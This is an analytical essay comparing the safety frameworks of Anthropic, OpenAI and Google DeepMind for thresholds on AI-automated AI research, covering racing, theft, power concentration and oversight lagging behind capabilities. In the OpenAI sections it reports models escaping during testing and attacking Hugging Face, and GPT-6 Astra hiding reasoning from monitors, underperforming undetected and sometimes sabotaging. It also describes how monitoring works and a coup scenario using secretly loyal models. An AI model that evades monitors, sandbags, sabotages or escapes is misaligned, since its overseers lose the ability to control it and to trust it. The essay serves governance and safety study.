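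Anthropic said in the changelog that it would not count constant or slowing progress toward the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. If other factors continue to slow research by as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument that the existing trend will continue. But AI tools that double the pace this year might triple it next year, and a chip shortage might end. The steady pace until then would have given little warning of the jump. Anthropic can partly allow for this because the test lets it act on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

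The July wording fits Anthropic's worry about threats that develop very quickly. If progress is steady, the people who test models and write laws have as much time as before.

The acceleration test fits the worry about the balance of power less well, because power depends on who is ahead. For example, a developer with AI tools might advance by one unit a year and a rival without them by half a unit. If one unit is a 9-fold scale-up, the developer achieves a 729-fold scale-up in three years and the rival a 27-fold one. The developer's advantage has grown by a factor of 27, but Anthropic would not count this as meeting the test because the developer's own progress has not accelerated. This objection is much weaker if rivals have similar tools, because they would all keep pace with one another.

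Loss of control doesn't explain the wording either, because that risk doesn't depend on speed and Anthropic covers it with a separate threshold. The acceleration test is meant to detect a feedback loop. Anthropic says it wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has found this difficult to turn into a test.

Revising a threshold while a company's models are approaching it invites suspicion, and Anthropic's July revision did make the acceleration test harder to meet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Mowshowitz called the new wording harder to parse but fine. He also expects any leading developer whose model crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way to move the line or find some other way to ignore the event. In November, however, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from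 Lagging Indicators* that the company based this finding on what it expected from future models.

### The recommended safeguards

Before 2026, Anthropic listed the safeguards it would put in place itself. It now gives two lists for each threshold, one of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks every developer should do. The second list is stricter. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument on three points, each addressing a different danger.

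| What the developer should show | Likely safeguards | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| No user or thief, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Security at roughly SL4, and restrictions that well-funded attackers cannot reliably get around | Proliferation |
| Malicious insiders with the highest level of access gain no significant help in causing one | Internal rules, divided access and monitoring that bind everyone up to the chief executive | Concentration of power inside the company |
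| Models have no dangerous goals from training, deliberate or accidental, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves | Restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people | Loss of control |

Two of these points reverse positions that Anthropic took in 2025. Its AI research thresholds then required no protection against misuse by customers, but Anthropic now recommends that developers consider customers who work for a powerful state. In 2025 it also excluded many insiders from the threats its security had to stop. The new recommendation covers even the most privileged technical employees, who could secretly modify a model or use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

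The recommendation on dangerous goals also accounts for how automation could make the evidence less reliable. By the time a model crosses this threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, and they may be good at deceiving people. Anthropic therefore wants analysts to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. This goes further than the sabotage reports of 2025 and early 2026 because it covers possible manipulation of the assessment itself.

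These safeguards only partly address the shift in power between states. SL4 security would not stop a government from lawfully obtaining an automated researcher from a company in its own country, and it would help that government preserve its lead by keeping rival states out. Limits on the chief executive would not help either if the orders came from the government. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a developer might have to consider this case when it argues that no state-backed user will cause a catastrophe, but none of the listed safeguards deals with it. Anthropic comes closest with a general recommendation that countries harmonise their AI rules and a provision that developers under a credible shared safety regime need not guard their weights against one another.

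Anthropic recommends fairly specific safeguards against the concentration of power inside a company, but never explains what a malicious chief executive might do with automated researchers. Forethought's scenario of a coup using secretly loyal models would supply that explanation, along with a reason to check whether anyone has deliberately trained a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic's stated grounds, however, concern international security and the global balance of power, so concentration of power within a company appears only in the safeguards.

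Anthropic's own plans fall short of its recommendations here, because it does not promise SL4 security or rules that bind its chief executive. It plans research projects on security, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and a central record of all critical AI development. AI systems would search that record for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate, which is awkward if the chief executive is one of the possible threats. There are some checks, however. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board and can demand an external review.

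Progress on these plans has been uneven. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical of running its work on isolated networks within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It made more progress on finding ways around its own restrictions before attackers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed that goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with outside testers it pays for finding weaknesses. But it made the comparison on its filters for biological weapons, so the result is not evidence about the misuse of automated AI research.

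### Racing and the promise to pause

Anthropic cites racing between developers to explain why it will not promise to follow its own recommendations, not to justify the threshold. It argues that the overall risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and said in February that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument applies to weapons thresholds as much as to automated research, so it is part of the policy's general design.

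In its announcement, Anthropic said it could not expect governments to solve the problem soon, because its tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case that risks were high and the political climate was hostile to regulation. It also said that some safeguards were too hard for one company, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 security is not currently possible. That example overstates the difficulty for automated research, where Anthropic recommends only about SL4.

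Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, argued for the lower level as an individual in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

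Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. A developer may be unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous, and pausing during that period would make it look alarmist. A leading developer can also propose a truce more credibly than one that has stopped competing. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold such as the one for AI research could have forced a damaging pause, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that models were below it. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but a threshold is less useful if the people applying it have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't been reached.

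In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, Anthropic's default has changed. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if other developers did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead.

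Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic hasn't followed its own logic far enough. If only collective action can keep risks low, the company should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have committed to less demanding measures that would not make it fall behind its competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. This is a strong objection, because the collective action argument only justifies forgoing safeguards that would slow a developer down a lot.

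Others objected to the change itself. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding, and called the rewrite a meaningful breach of a promise. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic promises to give a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

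The collective action argument is also weak because every developer can make it, and better promises would not change that. If each developer carries on because it expects the others to, none will slow down, even if they all prefer a slower pace. Whether Anthropic's own case is sound depends on how its rivals would react to a pause, and the policy contains no evidence on that.

### When Anthropic would still delay

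Anthropic's policy still includes two promises to delay, both in Appendix A. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the AI research threshold. Crossing the threshold can therefore affect whether Anthropic continues development, but only in certain competitive situations.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence instead shows that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's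 better safeguard that costs about the same, but does not necessarily commit to delaying for it.

A large lead is one of the conditions for a coup in Forethought's scenario. In Appendix A, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will require an argument that follows its recommendations for the industry, which include limits on the chief executive. The appendix thus comes closest to making those limits binding in the case where they matter most. Anthropic doesn't mention this benefit and justifies the appendix only as a way to help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom".

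If Anthropic and two competitors all have automated researchers, and one competitor has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are safe. Yet pressure from rivals is strongest in this situation. Even in other situations, Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which one it is in.

Karnofsky would not consider this gap a serious loss. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would prefer that everyone held back but gains by going ahead itself, and conditional promises can help by reassuring the others. Karnofsky strongly doubts that AI companies are in this position. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and he describes the appendix as more a signal of Anthropic's intentions than a solution to the race. If he is right, a broader promise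 would set Anthropic back a great deal and change little. But a promise to delay whenever its closest competitors did would have been worth making if he is wrong about just those companies.

Since April 2026 the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover. At the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

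## OpenAI's framework and oversight that falls behind

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Both state a reason beside each threshold, so readers have less to infer than they do with Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's stated worry in 2023 was that automated research could cause an explosion in capabilities, but since 2025 it has been that the company's own oversight would not keep up.

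### Model autonomy in 2023

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) put AI research in a broader category, "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to acquire resources, survive on its own and copy itself off the company's computers. OpenAI justified the category mainly by the risk of misuse, since an autonomous model would let people run harmful operations that adapt to changing conditions and resist attempts to stop them. It added that self-improvement requires autonomy.

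AI research mattered at the top two of the category's four levels. A model reached "high" if it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a working codebase, and those tasks were a significant step toward self-improvement. OpenAI expected such a model to speed up AI research immediately, but thought the improvements might be limited because the model would not have shown it could sustain them and would still need computing power. A model reached "critical" if it could survive and replicate profitably with little instruction, escape despite the security of the time, or conduct AI research with full autonomy, for instance by finding and validating a way to double the efficiency of computing power.

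OpenAI explained that a model able to replicate and escape would be very hard to control and might adapt to people trying to shut it down. For autonomous research, it wrote only that the model "could set off an intelligence explosion". That term means only very fast progress, and OpenAI did not say whom it would harm or how. In the same document, it justified the critical level for biological weapons by the millions of deaths that a new pathogen could cause. OpenAI may have had loss of control in mind for research too, since it grouped research with escape, but it did not say so.

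Based on this brief reasoning, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at the critical level after safeguards, and to deploy only models at medium or below. It also called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

### A category of its own

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI tests its major models for tracked capabilities and prepares safeguards against them. Replication and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without direction became research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not given thresholds.

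OpenAI treated self-improvement separately because it saw a distinct risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with severe consequences that are hard to predict. The harm is described as vaguely as it was in 2023, but the term "hard-to-track" is new. If people cannot follow the acceleration, they may fail to respond to it, which is the start of an argument that safeguards could lag behind capabilities.

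The explanation also fits poorly with the five criteria OpenAI adopted in the same version. A risk must meet all five before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Whether self-improvement meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path that someone can identify from the capability to severe harm | Only with added premises about why oversight falls behind and what goes wrong as a result |
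| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Only if skill at research is a good guide to how far progress will outrun oversight |
| Severe | A threat model within the category that leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if harm that a later model does, or helps someone do, counts |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021 | Yes |
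| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to remedy | Only if nobody notices the acceleration, or can stop it, in time |

Self-improvement easily meets the fourth criterion. In 2021 a company could hire more researchers or buy more chips, but it could not hand its research over to AI.

The danger OpenAI describes is hard to measure. In the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI listed four tests, including PaperBench, in which a model tries to replicate published AI research. Such tests can indicate how good a model is at research. But on OpenAI's account, the danger depends on whether oversight keeps up, and a PaperBench score doesn't measure that.

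OpenAI described the risk as only "potentially" irremediable. A company can stop an acceleration by taking its models off research work, and OpenAI's remedy at the higher threshold is to halt development. The harm becomes irremediable if, for example, a model escapes or a customer builds a weapon before anyone reacts. It could also be irremediable if the company didn't dare to stop because its rivals would continue, but OpenAI does not make this argument about racing.

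OpenAI might have made self-improvement a research category under its own definitions. These categories include capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks, which fairly describes faster AI research. OpenAI also based its criteria partly on Meta's framework, which sets no threshold for AI research. But moving self-improvement to the research categories would have removed the duty to halt development, so OpenAI made the more cautious choice, though its criteria don't fully support it.

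### The two thresholds

Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI gives a risk and a response for each.

| Level | What the model can do | Stated risk | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024 | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and OpenAI must already have made significant progress on the safety and security investments it will need at Critical | Security controls that meet the High standard |
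| Critical | Fully automate AI research. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation of improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustainably for several months | New capabilities and risks may appear so fast that current oversight practices cannot identify and reduce them, including risks to human control of the AI system | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

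OpenAI justifies its High threshold for self-improvement by arguing that the safeguards for Critical will take a long time to build, so a company that waited until Critical to start would finish too late. This concern about safeguards falling behind is a sensible reason to set an early milestone, but it does not describe any harm that a High model could do. OpenAI defines High in general as a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm. Its High threshold for biology fits that definition because it concerns novices making known weapons, whereas the one for self-improvement is closer to a deadline for starting work on the Critical safeguards.

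The time OpenAI has before the deadline depends on the interval between High and Critical, which OpenAI does not estimate. If getting from High to Critical would take two years at the 2024 pace, and the pace doubles at High, OpenAI has one year.

The response OpenAI requires is also narrower than its reason for the threshold. OpenAI mentions investments in safety research, operations and security, but only security is mandatory. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that clearly triggered safeguards against misaligned models, and tentatively suggested that self-improvement should also trigger them for models in internal use. This is a good objection, because a model that helps every researcher works inside the company, where it could do the most damage to research and safeguards. OpenAI lists a report on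 misalignment only as a possible requirement for any High model that can also act for long periods without direction.

OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold with a fuller version of the argument that safeguards will lag. Automated research would speed up both new capabilities and the risks that come with them, so OpenAI's staff could no longer find and reduce those risks in time. Anthropic put a similar argument in a changelog in 2024, whereas OpenAI gives it as the reason for the threshold. OpenAI also lists loss of control as one of the risks that oversight might miss. It does not explain here why a model would escape or resist people, although the framework's introduction gives challenges to human control as the only danger of self-improvement.

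The argument's weak point is that it refers to "current" practices. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, as OpenAI's example implies, practices built for that pace would probably fail when a generation takes four weeks. But OpenAI will have changed its practices by then, and AI may do much of the oversight. The argument holds only if oversight speeds up less than research, and OpenAI gives no reason in the framework to expect that.

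OpenAI has since produced evidence on both sides. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it expected models to do most of its security work soon. It also described a new monitoring system in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical violation seems likely, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. Because most of this work requires chips rather than people, a fivefold rise in the amount of research would not necessarily overwhelm it.

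Whether monitors can still detect misbehaviour is less certain. They partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next version, released in November, was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

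These results support OpenAI's concern that oversight can fall behind, but they don't mean that the models want to evade it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable, and even a developer that reached the same capability slowly would have the same problem. This is a reason to base the Critical threshold on what a model can do and hide, at least as much as on the pace of research.

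### Theft, power and rivals

OpenAI relies little on the other reasons. Its safeguards address proliferation, since the security controls required at High protect model weights from theft, but OpenAI does not say who would steal an automated researcher or what they would do with it. In the introduction to version 2, it gives "continual frontier AI proliferation" as a reason for AI companies to share their safety work, but there it means the growing number of companies that build advanced models.

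OpenAI's framework doesn't mention concentration of power. Its closest provision requires OpenAI's approach to Critical models to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. In principle this could cover an executive who wanted to make the models secretly loyal to himself, as in Forethought's scenario. But OpenAI lets its chief executive, or the chief executive's designee, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the tests, can only make recommendations. The board can reverse the decision if it learns of the problem.

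Racing appears only in a clause on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it sets three further conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
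- OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim, in order to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported the clause as a significant loosening, because OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk. In the commentary on version 2, the author approved of the clause, particularly the promise to stay ahead of the other developer, but did not trust OpenAI to keep that promise. The author also thought the clause might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

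Under this clause, racing is a reason to allow weaker safeguards rather than to require stronger ones, as it is under the similar provision Anthropic adopted in 2024. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on the rival with the weakest protections, whose protections OpenAI must exceed by an unspecified margin.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's model adds little risk. This reasoning does not apply to self-improvement, where the danger at Critical is that OpenAI's research advances faster than its oversight. A rival in the same position would add a second danger without reducing the first. Read strictly, the condition about overall risk should therefore almost never allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards for self-improvement. But OpenAI did not exempt self-improvement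 from the clause, and it judges for itself whether the condition holds.

### Whether the one-fifth test comes too late

The most detailed criticism of the Critical threshold, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026), argues that the threshold takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has met it. It also calls the marginal-risk clause an escape hatch.

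The first objection concerns the lagging indicator. If "several months" means six, the critique argues, about three years' worth of progress will have passed before the indicator is met. Six months at five times the normal pace is two and a half years' worth, but the estimate is reasonable because it allows for some progress while the pace is rising. A steady climb from the normal pace to five times that pace over two months would add another six months' worth. The result depends heavily on what "several" means, since three months at the fivefold pace is only 15 months' worth. The critique also notes that Anthropic's test requires only a doubling of the pace.

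If each generation of models took four weeks, OpenAI could produce six generations in six months, compared with about one at the 2024 pace. OpenAI is concerned that its staff will miss new risks when progress is this fast, yet this indicator would not require it to halt until that pace had lasted for months.

That would matter less if the leading indicator worked, because OpenAI has to halt when either indicator is met. The critique says the leading indicator also comes too late, since it requires a model that already does AI research better than the best people. But such a model might exist for some time before progress reached five times its 2024 pace, especially if chips were scarce. The stronger objection is that OpenAI describes the indicator only as a "superhuman research-scientist agent" and gives no test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published six months after the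 critique, still lists evaluations for High self-improvement but none for Critical, although it lists Critical evaluations for both biology and cybersecurity.

The critique's argument about measurement is right in substance but overstated. OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or explained how to compare generations. The critique illustrates the uncertainty of such measurements with Epoch AI's estimate of progress in training algorithms, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that this much uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration. But the upper end of the interval is only about three times the lower end, so a real fivefold change would probably be visible in a long enough record. A few months of data would be much noisier, and the critique notes that many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers measure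 even less precisely.

The complaint about outside evaluators concerns GPT-5.5. Government institutes and private testers examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, but nobody outside OpenAI evaluated its capability for self-improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in third parties only when it decides that a release warrants it. Outsiders would also find self-improvement harder to judge, because the one-fifth test depends on the speed of OpenAI's internal research, which they would need confidential records to determine.

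OpenAI does not appear to have replied. Its framework contains a partial answer. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and to require additional ones during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. It took a similar approach to cybersecurity in August 2026, when it applied its strictest security to Astra on preliminary evidence that the model might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. But a cyber capability is easier to establish early. Astra showed it by finding unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and turning them into a working attack, whereas no single test can show that research will stay five times faster for months.

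An incident in July 2026 is better evidence that the threshold is too high. In the breakout described earlier, OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's oversight had thus failed to identify a new risk to human control, which is the situation the company associates with Critical. Yet no model it had released by then had reached even High for self-improvement. The incident indicates that oversight can fall behind long before research runs at five times the 2024 pace. However, one failure does not show that oversight was inadequate everywhere, and OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks, partly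 by pausing some of its training.

The critique proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. It expected this to be roughly two years away. This threshold would be easier to check than OpenAI's and would probably be reached sooner. It would also measure a model's ability to do long tasks rather than the pace of research, which fits the evidence that Astra became harder to oversee as its abilities grew.

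### Self-improvement as a source of lost control

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI now lists self-improvement as a source of loss of control, together with deception and misalignment, rather than as its own category.

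OpenAI divides most of these risks into three tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the upper two repeat the High and Critical definitions of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. The tiers for loss of control are different:

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes tasks with many steps, but not at the level of an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
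| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of tests and can evade monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

None of these tiers mentions AI research or its pace. A stealthy model could reach tier 3 without speeding up research, and a model that made research five times faster would not fit tier 2 if it could not hide anything from its monitors. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". This suggests it regards its approach to self-improvement as more settled, presumably because the older framework already has thresholds for it.

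OpenAI probably changed its reason from lagging safeguards to loss of control more because of the law than because of new thinking about the danger. The European code already treats AI's autonomous improvement of AI as a possible source of loss of control, and OpenAI wrote its document to satisfy that code. OpenAI also said that it would keep using the *Preparedness Framework* to define its own approach to the most serious risks, so both reasons remain in use, each in a separate document.

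The legal document also covers OpenAI's internal models less fully than its released ones. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. An automated researcher would do much of its work inside the company before any release. If that work moved too fast for the safety staff to keep up, but no model misbehaved, the *Preparedness Framework* would still be the relevant document.

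### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI rated none of its three GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement. On 17 November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it rated below High. It described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at High that it had deployed externally, so it had not given that rating to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. This description doesn't rule out an unreleased model having reached High earlier.

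OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement required almost nothing new under its framework. A High rating for self-improvement requires the same security standard as a High rating for biology, which OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6. Astra was also Critical for cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards even during development. Anthropic had been in a similar position with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI did take further steps to monitor Astra and check its alignment. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting that Astra had reached High, but did not expect these steps to be enough in the cases where they would matter most.

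More importantly, by OpenAI's own reasoning, the deadline for preparation has arrived. It wrote in 2025 that by this point it would need to have made significant progress toward the safeguards for Critical. Its new monitoring and stricter isolation of research computers count as progress, but the framework doesn't include a way to judge whether such progress is sufficient or specify the safeguards that would allow development to continue at Critical.

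### The promised revision

In August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and promised to revise the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. It cited the Hugging Face incident, Astra's cyber capabilities and rapid progress in its internal research. Meanwhile, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

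The new version does not appear to have been published by early December. In November OpenAI was still rating its models by the High and Critical levels, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes safeguards from research through to release. The official reason for the self-improvement thresholds is therefore still the one from April 2025. OpenAI said in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity in September under the old text. OpenAI described the additional safeguards in announcements and a system card instead of an updated framework. The same could happen with self-improvement, where OpenAI would have less time to update the framework.

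OpenAI's recent statements apply the argument about lagging safeguards to capabilities in general, without singling out automated research. In August, OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure models must stay ahead of their capabilities. In September, it called for safeguards that keep pace and a willingness to slow down when they are not sufficient. If the revised framework requires this for every capability, OpenAI will need to explain what additional danger automated research poses.

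## Google DeepMind's framework and society's ability to govern AI

OpenAI worries that its own oversight will fall behind, while Google DeepMind's stated concern is wider. It warns that AI's ability to do AI research, which it calls ML R&D (machine-learning research and development), may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), most of the explanation of how this could happen is in a table column on how well developers should guard a model's weights, so it mostly covers what someone who stole the weights could do.

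This is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It appears to be the latest, since it is the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's website. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described changes to the framework as late as September, but they match the ones made in April.

### The two thresholds

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold, or Critical Capability Level, at the minimum ability a model would need to do so. Two of these levels are for AI research.

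| Level | What puts a model at this level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Developers have used it to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates | SL3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | It can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | SL4 |

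For its acceleration level, Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster counts as "substantially" or which years count as historical. Anthropic, by contrast, uses a doubling of the pace, and OpenAI uses a fivefold increase.

Whether a model reaches this level depends on both what it can do and what developers have done with it. If Google DeepMind finished a very capable model and left it unused for three months, the model would stay below the threshold during that time, although someone who stole it could use it immediately. The company partly addresses this with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly earlier to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

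Google DeepMind may judge both levels partly from its own experience of speeding up research. When testing for weapons or hacking risks, testers have to allow for attackers who work harder than the testers did to get the most out of a model. But the company doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own results should be a fairly good guide.

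The automation level is close to Anthropic's replacement test but stricter about cost, since Anthropic allows up to five times the cost of the staff. "Any team" could mean every team or at least one team. The first reading fits the recommended security better, because a model that could replace only one small, specialised team would hardly need protection against states.

### What a thief could do

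Google DeepMind argues that once a model reaches the acceleration level, someone with unrestricted access to it could much more easily develop stronger models and gain other dangerous capabilities. Theft of the model might therefore have a significant and long-lasting effect on society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework argues that if a model at the automation level were stolen, a thief with enough computing power could soon have capabilities far beyond those in the framework's other thresholds. That could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against attackers whose AI is improving rapidly and may be superhuman.

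Google DeepMind makes the fullest argument from proliferation among the three companies' current frameworks. It describes what whoever obtained the model would do with it and, at the higher level, adds the condition that they would need a lot of computing power. It doesn't name the likely thieves, but that condition suggests states and large companies, which fits the recommendation of SL4.

Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL3 at the lower level is harder to defend, because SL3 is not designed to stop states. The company justifies it by saying that it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. Anthropic's results with experimental scaffolding for Claude Opus 4.6 partly support this. But a thief might also copy the surrounding software or use the model to help rebuild it, and a rival AI laboratory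 would already have its own workflows. The argument is strongest for theft by criminals, but they would gain the least from an automated researcher.

For its other thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends SL2+, which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

| Threshold | Security | Reason for more protection | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|---|
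| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Harmful manipulation | SL2+ | None stated | Harm develops slowly, and social defences are possible |
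| AI research: acceleration | SL3 | Theft could weaken society's ability to adapt and govern | Weights do less without the workflows around them |
| AI research: automation | SL4 | There may be no defence against rapidly improving AI | None strong enough to outweigh the danger |

Theft is possible for every risk in Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind accepts weaker security for cyberattacks and manipulation because it relies on society to adapt to them, but it fears that society won't be able to adapt to automated AI research. The high security levels for AI research therefore depend on safeguards falling behind at least as much as on proliferation.

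### If nobody steals the model

The claim that society cannot adapt in time does not depend on anyone stealing the model's weights. A model reaches the acceleration level only once AI progress is already substantially faster, and that can happen while its weights are secure. Legislators would then have less time to prepare, even if all of the progress came from Google.

A theft might not shorten the time society has to govern AI. If the thief advances at half of Google's pace, the most capable model still arrives on the same date. The theft adds a developer that may ignore laws and skip safety tests, which is a serious danger, but a different one from having too little time. The thief would speed up the frontier only by overtaking Google or by pushing others to go faster. Google DeepMind expects that nobody will put much more effort into AI research, which would make overtaking less likely.

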